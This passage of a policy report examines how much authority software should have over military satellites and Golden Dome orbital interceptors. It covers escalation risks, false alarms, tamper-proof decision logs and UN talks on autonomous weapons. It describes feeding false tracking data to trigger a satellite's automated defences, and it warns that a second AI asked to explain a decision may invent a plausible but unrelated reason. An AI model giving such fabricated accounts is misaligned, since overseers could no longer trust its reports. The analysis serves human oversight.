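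The table therefore suggests three rules. A person should approve the response if detection, analysis and approval all fit into the time left. If there is time for the crew to decide but not for headquarters to do so, the crew needs conditional authority. The satellite should act alone only if its crew cannot reach it or could not decide in time, and only within limits a commander has already set.

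### Five responses, from recording to striking

A satellite with one minute to act might be able to take a picture, jam the other spacecraft or fire at it. A mistake would have very different consequences in each case, so the time left does not determine which response the software may choose.

| Response | What a mistake could cost | Reasonable authority for software |
|---|---|---|
| Record the approach | Some power, memory and observing time | Always |
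| Shut a sensor | The service that the sensor provides | Yes, for a short set period |
| Move away | Propellant, lost service, or a close approach to another object | Yes, within a set distance and propellant limit, if nobody can approve it in time |
| Jam the other spacecraft | The first hostile act in a crisis, or interference with other users | No, unless senior commanders have approved the target and conditions |
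| Strike the other spacecraft | Debris, permanent loss and possibly a war | No |

Shutting a sensor can be dangerous even though the satellite can open it again. A satellite that photographs ports can sensibly close its shutter against a laser. But a missile-warning satellite that closes its sensor for ten minutes is blind for about a third of an intercontinental missile's flight, and an opponent might shine a laser at it to cause that blindness. Moving slightly while continuing to watch may be safer for such a satellite, so each kind of satellite needs its own ranking of responses.

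Moving away is not always safe either, because the satellite's new path may take it towards a third country's spacecraft. A commander could approve several escape routes in advance, and the software could pick the one with the most clearance. Ground controllers would have to update the routes regularly, because an outdated route could take the satellite straight towards a spacecraft that arrived after the route was approved.

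General Whiting said in August 2026 that the U.S. joint force needs destructive weapons as well as jammers, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint force needs kinetic and non kinetic weapons for space war* (2026). His command's two main priorities for 2029 to 2033 are "integrated space fires" and ways to counter large constellations in low orbit. He did not propose that software should decide when to fire.

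### How another government might read a defensive move

In *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space*, Nivedita Raju (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) names four things that affect whether a state sees an act in space as escalatory: the target, the capability used, the effect and the wider consequences. These factors offer a way to judge how dangerous a response might look to the other side.

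Suppose an American missile-warning satellite detects an unknown object and has lost contact with its crew. Its software moves it 40 km along its orbit, exactly as the designers intended, but the move brings it close to a Russian satellite that carries messages for nuclear forces.

This is dangerous because of the target. In Raju's view, even a perceived threat to a satellite that supports nuclear command is extremely escalatory, and an unannounced close approach is one example. Moscow would see only the approach. The American crew could not explain it, because with the link down they might not know their satellite had moved.

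The move should look less threatening because the satellite has used no weapon, but Russia cannot be certain that it carries none. If the satellite had instead jammed the unknown object, the capability might still seem fairly mild, since Raju notes that non-kinetic methods such as jamming can appear less escalatory. A physical strike would be much more alarming, partly because no state has ever struck another state's satellite and nobody knows how the victim would respond.

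Even if the software jams a satellite for only two minutes, the satellite's owner does not know that the jamming will stop and, having lost contact in a crisis, may assume the worst. The owner may also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. Raju considers this a serious possibility because equipment and people fail so often in space operations.

The consequences may reach people who have nothing to do with the dispute. Jamming reported in Estonia in 2024 closed air routes that needed GPS. A 2022 cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network, which several governments blamed on Russia, affected users in several countries as well as the Ukrainian military. Software on a satellite usually cannot find out who depends on the signal it is about to interrupt.

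Raju does not give the four parameters numerical weights, and accepts that the likelihood of escalation depends heavily on the political context. Software therefore cannot simply calculate whether a response is too dangerous. People can rule out whole types of action beforehand, such as a strike. They can also list satellites that support nuclear forces and forbid the software to approach or jam them. This list will be incomplete, because governments do not reveal every satellite's purpose and one satellite may serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

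Allies may not agree on such a list. Raju cites Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, which appear to have worried American officials enough for them to caution Kyiv. If two governments operated a defensive satellite together, they would have to settle any differences over the list before its software acted for both.

#### The case for being unpredictable

Charles Galbreath, a retired Space Force colonel, wants satellites to move often, refuel and change equipment in orbit. In *A Broader Look at Dynamic Space Operations*, Galbreath (2025) argues that this would confuse an adversary about what each satellite can do and force it to spend time and resources finding out. The uncertainty might delay or prevent an attack. He also wants the United States to use decoys.

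Raju fears the same uncertainty because it leads states to assume the worst. Both views could be right, but about different opponents. A government planning a surprise attack might hold back if it could not tell where its targets would be. A government that feared an attack might shoot at a satellite that made a sudden move near its warning system.

Raju's concern seems more important for automatic responses. A commander who orders a surprising manoeuvre can consider the current crisis and warn other governments if necessary, but software that has lost contact can do neither. A sensible compromise would be to state publicly that satellites acting alone will only move away from other objects, while keeping the exact trigger distances secret, because publishing them would invite the same manipulation as Starlink's published threshold.

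### False alarms and false data

An opponent might be able to trigger a satellite's defences without approaching it, by feeding the software false evidence that something is approaching. It could corrupt the tracking data that ground stations send, or broadcast false navigation signals so that the satellite miscalculates its position. It could then jam the link to the ground, since loss of contact is the usual condition for letting the software act alone. The satellite might waste propellant, leave its assigned position or interfere with a spacecraft that posed no threat, all within its instructions.

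Even without an opponent, a good detector produces many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that one close approach in 1,000 is a real attack. The software recognises 99 per cent of attacks but also raises an alarm for 1 per cent of harmless approaches. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

0.001 × 0.99 / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

If the software waits for a second, equally good sensor to agree, and the two sensors' errors are independent, the probability rises to about 91 per cent. The sensors should work in different ways, for example an onboard camera and a radar on the ground. Two programs that analyse the same false data would agree and still be wrong, as happened on DART.

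Whether 9 per cent is enough depends on the response. If p is the probability that the attack is real, acting makes sense when

p × (loss prevented) > (1 − p) × (loss caused by acting on a false alarm)

If there is a 9 per cent chance that an attack is real, the loss prevented by acting must be at least about ten times the loss caused. Moving the example satellite at the last moment shortens its life by about a month. If it has ten years left, a successful attack would take away 120 months, so it should move. It should not fire at the other spacecraft, because a mistake could start a war, which would do far more harm than the loss of any satellite. At 91 per cent, jamming might be justified, but about one use in eleven would still be a mistake, which is a poor record for a weapon.

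The calculation assumes that moving works and that false alarms are occasional. An opponent who could trigger a last-minute dodge every month would use up a year's worth of propellant every year. The commander should therefore limit the propellant the software may use in total, as well as for each move. Once it reached the total limit, the satellite would only record any further approach and wait for instructions.

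### Where to put the thresholds, limits and records

#### Thresholds

Oktenli wants the Space Force to put specific thresholds in its basic doctrine, but they don't belong there. The doctrine is public, so any opponent could read them, and 50 km may be a sensible distance for one satellite and far too close for another.

The doctrine could instead specify who may set thresholds, who must review them and how long they last. The thresholds themselves could go into a classified order for each satellite, similar to Devitt's advance control directive. This would keep Oktenli's main idea that somebody should make these choices in writing before a crisis.

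#### Limits

His second step depends on which limits are permanent. A hardware lock is hard for an intruder to remove by radio. For example, a jammer could have a switch that stays off unless it receives a separate code from the ground. But if a lock turned out to be a mistake, nobody could remove it, and a satellite may fly for fifteen years. Hardware suits the few prohibitions that a commander never expects to lift, while limits on distance and propellant belong in software that authorised people can update.

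Oktenli wants this done before 2027, when he expects tests of refuelling and autonomous manoeuvre to lead directly to operational missions. That looks early for refuelling. The Space Force's 15-year plan includes possibly fielding the technology between 2030 and 2035, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Command Laying Foundation for Maneuver Warfare*, and General Saltzman called the dates notional. Whiting said in April 2026 that Space Command was still probably "a long way" from having real doctrine on manoeuvre warfare.

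Starting now still makes sense because engineers choose a satellite's hardware years before launch. Whiting's command also plans wargames and exercises with real spacecraft, where planners could test different thresholds. They could include spoofed data, lost links and harmless approaches by other spacecraft, and count how often the software responded to the wrong thing.

#### Records

The third step is the most useful and probably the easiest. *Decisions without deciders*, an August 2026 Space Review article about automated decisions in military space systems, says a record should include what the system observed and with what confidence, which options it had and how it scored them, and which version of the software was running. An ordinary log might show only that the satellite fired its thrusters at 03:12, while a better one would show that the software estimated the object was 38 km away,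 with 80 per cent confidence, and scored moving east above closing the satellite's shutter.

Reviewers need to know the options to judge the choice, and they need the software version because engineers may have retrained the model by the time anyone investigates. The article also warns against asking a second AI model to explain the decision afterwards, since it may produce a plausible reason unrelated to what happened.

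Oktenli adds that the record should be cryptographically secure. A common method is to link the entries in a chain:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a function that turns any data into a short code, and hₙ is the code for entry n. Because each code depends on the one before it, changing an old entry changes every later code. Reviewers who already hold a trusted copy of the latest code can detect the change. If the satellite has been out of contact, it also needs a secret key to sign the codes, or an intruder could rewrite the whole chain.

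This protects the record from alteration, but it cannot ensure that the original sensor data is accurate. The satellite also has to survive long enough to send the record. Sending one megabyte over a 9.6-kilobit-per-second relay would take about 14 minutes, so the satellite should send a short summary first and the images later.

Even a perfect record would not settle who is responsible. *Decisions without deciders* deals mainly with software that allocates communications and other services. It proposes a named authority who can override the software's decisions and must answer for them, with the legal basis established in advance. Oktenli wants responsibility to follow the chain of command but does not identify who in that chain would hold it. For a defensive satellite, the best candidate is the commander who signed the thresholds. That commander should also be able to suspend the software's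 authority after reading the record.

### Jackal and the weapons announced in September 2026

Oktenli thinks a spacecraft called Jackal makes the problem urgent. True Anomaly, a Colorado company, built the small satellite to approach and inspect other objects in orbit. Oktenli asks who would hold authority when Jackal independently decides to approach or intercept a hostile spacecraft, but he gives no technical evidence that it can make such a decision.

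A satellite can control its own approach to another object without choosing which object to approach. Software may need to control the last few hundred metres because small corrections are needed faster than people can send them. The software has little authority if an operator has selected the object, approved the approach and set a minimum distance. It would have much more if it monitored a region of space and chose what to inspect.

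Jackal's record in orbit does not show which kind it is. True Anomaly launched the first two Jackals in March 2024 but could not carry out the planned rendezvous. The following month, the Space Force chose True Anomaly and Rocket Lab for a demonstration called Victus Haze, originally planned for 2025. Each company supplies a spacecraft, and the two spacecraft are meant to practise approaching and inspecting each other after a launch at short notice. The exercise mainly tests how fast people can respond to a suspicious satellite. It does not require Jackal to decide by itself what to approach, and the public descriptions do not make clear whether a person must approve each step.

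Even less is known about the orbital weapons that Troy Meink announced on 14 September 2026. He said that the Space Force has "on-orbit space control weapons capable of defending the joint force", and called his wording "very well thought out", according to Albon (2026), in *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons*. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*, reports that he would not identify the type of weapon or discuss whether the Space Force had tested it. He also did not say how many weapons there are or when they were launched. His reported remarks do not cover how much the weapons' software may decide.

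Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, suggested that the U.S. weapons in orbit might be jammers (Smith, 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*). This is an informed guess: she assumes the United States has jammers in orbit, as she says Russia and China do. If she is right, the weapons might not have needed a senior review, under the directive's exemption for non-lethal force.

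Meink also used "defending" broadly, to cover the joint force's ships, aircraft and troops as well as satellites that protect themselves. Kiến Thức's *Mỹ lần đầu thừa nhận triển khai vũ khí trên quỹ đạo* (2026), a Vietnamese news site report, cites an unnamed American official who said the capability might include disabling a satellite that supports an attack on American forces or threatens American satellites. A Space Force spokesperson said commanders could use the weapons for attack as well as defence.

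A satellite can measure how close another object is, but it usually cannot tell whether a reconnaissance satellite thousands of kilometres away is sending the position of an American ship to a missile crew. That takes intelligence from many sources and a judgement about what the opponent is doing. A threshold written for a satellite's self-defence would be no use for defending ships, so a person should decide whether to use the weapon, even if it could act in seconds.

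Other governments may not accept the defensive label. The day after the announcement, the Chinese foreign ministry urged the United States to stop "preparing for war in outer space", according to *US-claimed deployment of orbital weapons 'exposes space hegemony'* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Samson expects China and Russia to cite the disclosure as evidence of American aggression or to justify their own weapons.

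American commanders hope that openness will deter attacks. A month earlier, Whiting had called for "credible, acknowledged" weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Should the US demonstrate its space weapons?* (2026). Meink argued that further details would defeat the purpose. He could perhaps reveal, without identifying the weapon, whether a person selects each target. Confirming that a person does might reassure other governments that a software error could not start an attack, but an opponent would also learn that jamming the weapon's communications link might disable it.

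## Missile interceptors in orbit: a decision measured in seconds

The United States is developing weapons in orbit for Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence, that must hit a missile while its engines are still burning. Once the missile's course is known, a weapon has only about two minutes to hit it and needs most of that time to get there, whereas a satellite avoiding another spacecraft usually has minutes or hours to spare. The United States therefore has to decide how much of the firing decision to leave to software.

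### The programme at the end of 2026

President Trump ordered the programme in January 2025. His order required the Pentagon to plan, "at minimum", for large numbers of orbital interceptors "capable of boost-phase intercept" (Stein, Lewis and Lair, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026). The boost phase is the first few minutes of a missile's flight, when its engines are still burning.

Twelve companies are building prototype interceptors under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion. They must pass four tests, called "gates": completing a design and testing its components, building a version that can fly in space, showing that it works there, and showing that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. In August 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said that the first gate was complete and that all the companies looked set to continue, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's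 Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). He will decide on production only after the fourth gate, when he knows whether the interceptors are affordable.

Golden Dome could start work before its most difficult weapon, the orbital interceptor, has passed its final test. The Pentagon wants the system to reach an initial capability by the summer of 2028 and to be complete in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The final test, in which an interceptor has to destroy a missile in flight, is planned for 2029, with purchases possible from 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*. Guetlein puts Golden Dome's cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

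Some experts doubt that the interceptors can work at all. Michael Griffin, who ran research and engineering at the Pentagon in Trump's first term, is one of two former officials who dismissed the idea in Defense Daily's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense From Space Almost Impossible, Former Trump Officials Say*. Guetlein thinks the interceptors are physically possible and that the open question is cost.

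### Where the time goes

The boost phase is attractive for interception because the missile has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. In space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and no one has found a reliable way to tell them apart. But current intercontinental missiles burn for only three to five minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

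Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, works through the case of a solid-fuel missile that burns for 180 seconds:

- **30 seconds after launch:** warning satellites can reliably detect the missile, which has climbed to about 7 km.
- **45 seconds:** the system has tracked it long enough to calculate a firing solution, meaning which interceptor could meet the missile, where and when.
- **75 seconds:** the interceptor fires, if the designers have allowed 30 seconds for a decision.
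- **175 seconds:** the interceptor hits. Stopping the engines any later would leave the warhead with nearly all the speed it needs.

The time to decide is whatever the other steps leave over:

time to decide = burn time − 5 − time to firing solution − interceptor's flight

A flight of 100 seconds leaves 180 − 5 − 45 − 100 = 30 seconds, or 35 without the 5-second margin.

The flight time depends on how far away the nearest interceptor is. An interceptor that accelerates at a until it reaches speed v, then coasts, covers a distance D in

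t = D/v + v/2a

Wright assumes the interceptor accelerates at 15 times Earth's gravity. To cover 510 km in 100 seconds, it must reach about 6.6 km per second relative to its orbit, and the satellite carrying it would weigh roughly two and a half tonnes. The table applies the formula to that interceptor at other distances, then to different missiles at 510 km. It ignores differences in the height at which the interceptor and missile would meet.

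| Case | Last useful moment to hit | Firing solution | Interceptor's flight | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180-second missile, interceptor 510 km away | 175 s | 45 s | 100 s | 30 s |
| Same missile, interceptor 300 km away | 175 s | 45 s | 68 s | 62 s |
| Same missile, interceptor 700 km away | 175 s | 45 s | 129 s | 1 s |
| Same missile, interceptor 955 km away | 175 s | 45 s | 167 s | None |
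| North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 | 165 s | 45 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Hwasong-18, protecting Alaska as well | 145 s | 45 s | 100 s | None |
| Russian missile aimed at Seattle | 150 s | 45 s | 100 s | 5 s |
| North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 | 285 s | 65 s | 100 s | 120 s |
| Missile designed to burn out in 60 seconds | 55 s | 45 s | 100 s | None |

The North Korean figures come from the American Physical Society, and the Seattle case from *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications*, a 2026 talk to the same society. No country is known to have the 60-second missile, but Pentagon studies concluded long ago that engineers could build one. If opponents did, removing people from the decision would not save the boost-phase defence, because the interceptor would have only ten seconds to arrive.

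Even if the decision time is 30 seconds, an operator cannot spend all of it thinking. The American Physical Society uses "decision time" for everything after the first estimate of the missile's path, including checks on whether the launch is real, what type of missile it is and whether the defences are working. The society's 2003 study left out communications and command and control, and *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, published in Physics Today, acknowledges that these could make interception harder. An operator might have ten seconds left after the software has finished its checks.

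### Buying time for a decision

More interceptors would mean that one is usually closer, which shortens the flight and leaves more time to decide. The American Physical Society estimates how many the United States would need to have one within reach of a single missile from North Korea:

| Missile | No time to decide | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Solid-fuel Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |

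The society made optimistic assumptions, such as perfectly reliable interceptors and no attempt to protect the northernmost cities. For ten Hwasong-18s launched together, the numbers rise to 16,000 and 36,000.

Allowing half a minute to decide whether to fire at one modern missile therefore requires 2,000 extra interceptors. At the society's estimate of roughly $20 million to $32 million each, they would cost $40 billion to $65 billion, although cheaper commercial launches could reduce that substantially. The number of interceptors the Pentagon buys will thus largely determine how much control humans can have. If it bought 1,600, a later commander who wanted to approve each shot would have to accept gaps in the defence.

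AI could shorten some of the steps, but it cannot make a missile's path indicate its destination any sooner. Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the twelve companies, has proposed a constellation called Brilliant Swarms, and its presenters appeared to argue that AI tracking would let interceptors fire very early. Wright thinks this would probably be a poor strategy. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, the missile travels less than 10 km, so the defence knows little about its type or direction. An interceptor fired then must carry extra fuel to correct its course. By 75 seconds the missile has gone about 70 km and its first stage has burned out, which confirms whether it uses solid or liquid fuel. Waiting would therefore help even if software made the decision. The American Physical Society accepts that better sensors and machine learning might gain some time, but it gives no figure.

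### What programme leaders have said

Officials have talked more about speed than about who approves a shot. Guetlein wants an integrated and automated architecture, according to *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, a report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. It also paraphrases Major General Mark Piper, a deputy director of operations at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. Piper said regional defence must move beyond isolated systems that depend on decisions made at human speed, towards an automated network that can respond in milliseconds.

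In July 2025 Guetlein spoke of using a network of sensors to "close the fire control loop" with interceptors from several services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*. Fire control means directing a weapon to its target, which software can do after a person has decided to shoot, so the phrase does not show that he wants software to make that decision.

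Major General Francisco Lozano, who manages the Army's missile programmes, said "We need to have more autonomously operated systems" when discussing missile launchers on the ground, according to GovConWire (2025). He wanted AI mainly to reduce the number of soldiers the launchers need.

Contractors have gone further. According to Defense One (2025), a Booz Allen executive named Wald described "moving the human from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop' for fire control" and thought this could cut the number of people involved from a dozen to two. An article reposted by the campaign blog Space4Peace (2025) quotes a speaker named Biltgen, who called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said a "full auto mode" might be necessary in some cases, after proper testing. Companies that hope to sell automated systems have a reason to favour automation, so these remarks are weak evidence of what the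 Pentagon will do.

Marcia Holmes, Guetlein's deputy, said in November 2026 that Golden Dome's command and control system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests. DefenseScoop found few details about the tests, so it is unclear if anyone taking part had to decide whether to fire. Space Command has said that it will keep control of the orbital interceptors, but that statement doesn't identify who within the command would make the decision.

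### Three ways to arm the system

Suppose the Pentagon builds enough interceptors to allow the 30 seconds. It could then arrange the decision in three ways:

| | A person approves each shot | A person arms the system in a crisis and can stop it | The system is always armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The officer on duty | The president or a senior commander arms it; the officer on duty can stop it | The officials who approve the rules and put the system into service |
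| **When** | Between 45 and 75 seconds after launch | Hours or days before launch, with a last chance to stop afterwards | Months or years before launch |
| **On what information** | A short track, the launch point and the software's estimate of the missile's type | Intelligence about the opponent's plans, expected launches and the state of the defences | Simulations, tests and forecasts of future missiles |
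| **If nobody acts** | The interceptor stays in orbit | The interceptor fires | The interceptor fires |

#### Approving each shot

This arrangement keeps a human in the loop but moves the decision down the chain of command. An officer with 30 seconds to decide cannot consult the president or even a general. The Arms Control Association drew the same conclusion from the 2003 study, writing that field commanders would have "little or no time to consult with superiors". An armed force that insisted on human approval for political reasons might give a major a decision it would normally reserve for the president.

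The officer would also depend almost entirely on the software. An article in The Space Review uses Golden Dome to argue that military AI should be able to show its reasoning. That reasoning would help commanders decide whether to arm the system and help investigators review a shot afterwards, but an officer with a few seconds to decide could hardly examine it. If ten missiles were launched at once, the officer would have to approve the interceptions as a group or approve each one without thinking.

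An opponent could also prevent the shot by jamming the link that carries the approval.

#### Arming in a crisis

Here the senior leader has time to think, and the officer on duty is on the loop. The design determines how much that officer can do. If the software fires at 45 seconds, the officer has almost no chance to prevent the launch. But the interceptor then flies for up to 130 seconds, and Wright's design includes communications equipment on the part that hits the missile. Engineers could perhaps let the officer order that part to miss. The officer would then have more time to stop a mistaken attack than to approve a correct one.

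Calling off an attack would still use up an interceptor. According to the American Physical Society, other interceptors take about 200 seconds to move into the gap it leaves. An opponent could exploit this by launching a cheap rocket first and the real missile a minute later. Jamming is also more dangerous here than when a person approves each shot, because the weapon can still fire after the officer loses the link and can no longer intervene.

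If Russia or China noticed that the system had been armed, they could take it as a sign that the United States was about to attack and wanted to block their retaliation. A president might delay arming the system to avoid giving that impression, leaving the country undefended when the missile came.

#### Leaving it armed

A permanently armed system avoids that problem and works against an unexpected launch. This matters because Golden Dome's purposes include stopping rogue attacks and "decapitation" strikes, which aim to kill a country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A rogue attack might come without a crisis beforehand, and a decapitation strike targets the people who would arm the system.

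The drawback is that people make the decision to fire long before they know the circumstances. If the software fired as soon as it had a firing solution and nobody could recall the interceptor, no human could intervene in time.

### Whether arming in advance is human control

The case for arming the system in advance is that it gives a person time to decide well. A president who spends an hour deciding whether to arm it against launches from one country for the next day probably exercises more judgement than an officer who approves a track in ten seconds. The decision resembles the conditional authorities in Space Force doctrine and the advance directives that Devitt proposes. The permitted action is also fairly narrow, since the interceptor hits a rocket that usually has nobody on board. Failing to intercept a missile could be disastrous, because one nuclear warhead could kill a million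 people in a major city, according to the American Physical Society.

That argument works only if the software can recognise the situation the president had in mind. A rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile, and may even be built from one. Wright notes that Russia's Start-1 launcher uses the stages of the Topol missile. A missile test also starts like an attack. The direction of flight helps to tell them apart, but a missile can set off in one direction and turn later. The launch location helps too, but the American Physical Society's sample launch site in North Korea is about 1 km from the Chinese border, so a small error could place the launch in China.

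The risk of a mistaken shot depends heavily on how long people leave the software armed. Suppose a region has 100 large rocket launches a year, none of them an attack, and the software misreads one launch in 1,000. A system armed continuously for ten years would see 1,000 launches and have a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistaken shot. If people armed it for only two weeks each year, it would see about 38 launches over the same ten years, and the chance would be about 4 per cent. Permanent arming could be nearly as safe against a country with only five launches a year, where the chance over ten years would be about 5 per cent. This error rate is invented, and the software might do worse in a crisis because an opponent would be trying to deceive it.

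Governments often announce space launches and missile tests, and the software could hold fire for any launch on an approved list. But an attacker could disguise an attack as an announced launch, so officials would have to check each announcement before adding the launch to the list.

A mistaken shot could kill astronauts or destroy another country's satellite. If it destroyed a Russian or Chinese test missile, the owner might conclude that the United States had begun a war. Even a correct shot could harm a third country. An interceptor usually destroys the booster and leaves the warhead intact, so a North Korean warhead aimed at the United States might fall in China, Russia or Canada and explode there. Timing the hit to prevent this may be impossible. The president could consider that danger, and perhaps discuss it with those governments, before arming the system, but neither an officer nor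 software could do so in 30 seconds.

#### What SIPRI's work adds

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI argue that AI can make nuclear war more likely even when it controls no nuclear weapons. It can shorten the time leaders have to decide, and people tend to accept its recommendations without checking them. They see the main danger as AI undermining the conditions people need to exercise judgement, more than removing people from the process. For example, an officer with ten seconds to approve each interceptor would still be part of the process but would have little time to exercise judgement.

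Chernavskikh and Palayer also distinguish between predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, and predictions of what people intend. AI can be good at the first but is unreliable at the second. This partly supports arming the interceptors in a crisis, because people would judge the opponent's intentions beforehand and software would calculate the missile's path.

They recall Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who chose not to report what turned out to be a false warning of a nuclear attack. The comparison is imperfect because a mistaken interceptor shot is much less destructive than a mistaken nuclear launch. But Petrov had time to doubt his computer, and an always-armed system would not give an operator that time.

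SIPRI also lists missile defence among the technologies that greater autonomy is likely to make more destabilising. States that fear losing their ability to retaliate may build more nuclear weapons or broaden the conditions for using them. A large American missile defence system would raise this fear in Russia and China even if a person controlled every interceptor, though they might worry more if the system could fire by mistake.

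The paper is a first step that draws on earlier research, and it does not measure how much any system raises the risk or discuss orbital interceptors specifically. It still offers suggestions that are useful here, such as cross-checking information from several sources, training users to challenge AI recommendations, and setting up military hotlines and systems for notifying other states.

#### Limits that would make advance arming safer

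Arming in a crisis seems the most defensible of the three arrangements if the permission is narrow. It should name the launch region, expire after a set number of hours, and require two independent kinds of sensor to confirm the launch. Permanent arming might be acceptable against a country that launches few rockets, because a surprise attack by one or two missiles is most plausible from such a country and mistakes would be rarest.

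The permission should also be limited to the boost phase. The Space Force also wants interceptors that can attack missiles later in flight, and Wright argues that satellites as light as those in Brilliant Swarms, at 40 to 80 kg, could attack them only then. A missile from North Korea coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves time for a person to approve the shot, so the need for speed would no longer justify leaving the decision to software.

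The American Physical Society warns that orbital interceptors would be potent anti-satellite weapons, possibly able to reach even geosynchronous orbit. A commander who armed the system against missiles would also have weapons that could destroy other countries' satellites, but American leaders have traditionally kept the decision to attack satellites for themselves. The software should therefore reject any target already in orbit unless those leaders have given separate approval.

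## International talks and law on autonomous weapons in space

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in one set of United Nations talks and weapons in space in another. A satellite that chooses a target and attacks it is relevant to both, but neither has covered such satellites in detail.

### Two sets of talks

The talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Any of its 128 member states can block a decision, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which prepares texts for them to consider.

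The UN General Assembly passed its first resolutions on preventing an arms race in space in 1981. *From the Legal Vacuum to Autonomous ASAT (Anti-Satellite Weapons)* (Ricci Bitti, 2025) describes the talks that followed. In 2013 a group of experts recommended voluntary measures, such as announcing space activities in advance. Another group tried to define a binding agreement in 2018 and 2019 but could not agree on a report. The Assembly backed a British proposal on responsible behaviour in space in 2020, with 164 votes in favour, and set up a working group to develop rules in 2021, with 150 in favour. That group ended in 2023 without an agreed report. A new group, due to finish in 2028, covers both treaties and voluntary rules.

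In *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) found that international debates had not yet explored AI in space security in any detail. They also found no binding rule that explicitly covers the use of AI in orbit. The Geneva talks have a similar gap. The scenarios UNIDIR wrote to help delegates apply the law to autonomous weapons cover air, land and sea, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

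The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to follow international law in space, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) applies to armed conflicts between states wherever they fight, including in space.

### What the Geneva experts agreed

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to governments the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains "elements" that could go into a future agreement, but it does not settle whether that agreement should be binding. The elements describe the weapons, confirm that the law of armed conflict applies, and cover human control, testing and other safeguards, and accountability.

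An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", this phrase lets the amount of control vary with the weapon and the circumstances. By the last session, the chair and the Turkish delegate referred to "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate". The chair said the final report also specifies how people exercise that control, which the Pentagon's phrase does not.

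Just before the adoption, Turkey stated its interpretation for the record, according to another United Nations transcript. It understood one paragraph to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". It added that the text should not require constant direct control at every stage. Under this interpretation, a satellite could carry out a pre-planned response while out of contact. No other delegation replied when the chair invited comments, but that does not make Turkey's interpretation the agreed one.

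The day before the adoption, the chair dropped a paragraph that, in the December draft, would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law of armed conflict. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The deletion matters for satellites because a weapon may spend years in orbit before anyone uses it, and a rule that covers only use would not stop a government from launching it.

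### Whether "lethal" and "weapon" cover attacks on satellites

The negotiators' description of lethal autonomous weapons seems to cover weapons that can destroy satellites, even though destroying an uncrewed satellite may kill nobody. The negotiators tried defining "lethal" and then removed the definition, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. The December draft did not exclude systems that damage or destroy objects. The chair later put on record that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

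The same test applies to missile interceptors in orbit. The group considered proposals based on a system's purpose or main function but did not adopt them, so a government could not exclude an interceptor by calling it defensive. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that people have identified and a class of targets from which software chooses. The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction. An interceptor allowed to attack any missile from a certain region would be covered, though that would not make it illegal.

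The word "weapon" is harder to apply. The December draft described a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. As with the Pentagon's directive, it is unclear whether an inspection satellite's robotic arm counts as a weapon before somebody uses it as one. It is also unclear whether a jammer counts, because part of the description depends on a system's effects, according to the chair, and a jammer may leave its target undamaged. The Geneva text could therefore fail to cover the two kinds of satellite that are easiest to deploy without admitting to having a weapon.

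Russia and China use a different test in their draft treaty on space weapons. The 2014 version covers objects in space produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt the normal functioning of other objects. That would include a jammer in orbit but not a repair satellite, unless its owner converted it for one of those purposes. A spacecraft could therefore count as a weapon in one forum but not in the other.

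### Why there is no treaty on autonomous weapons

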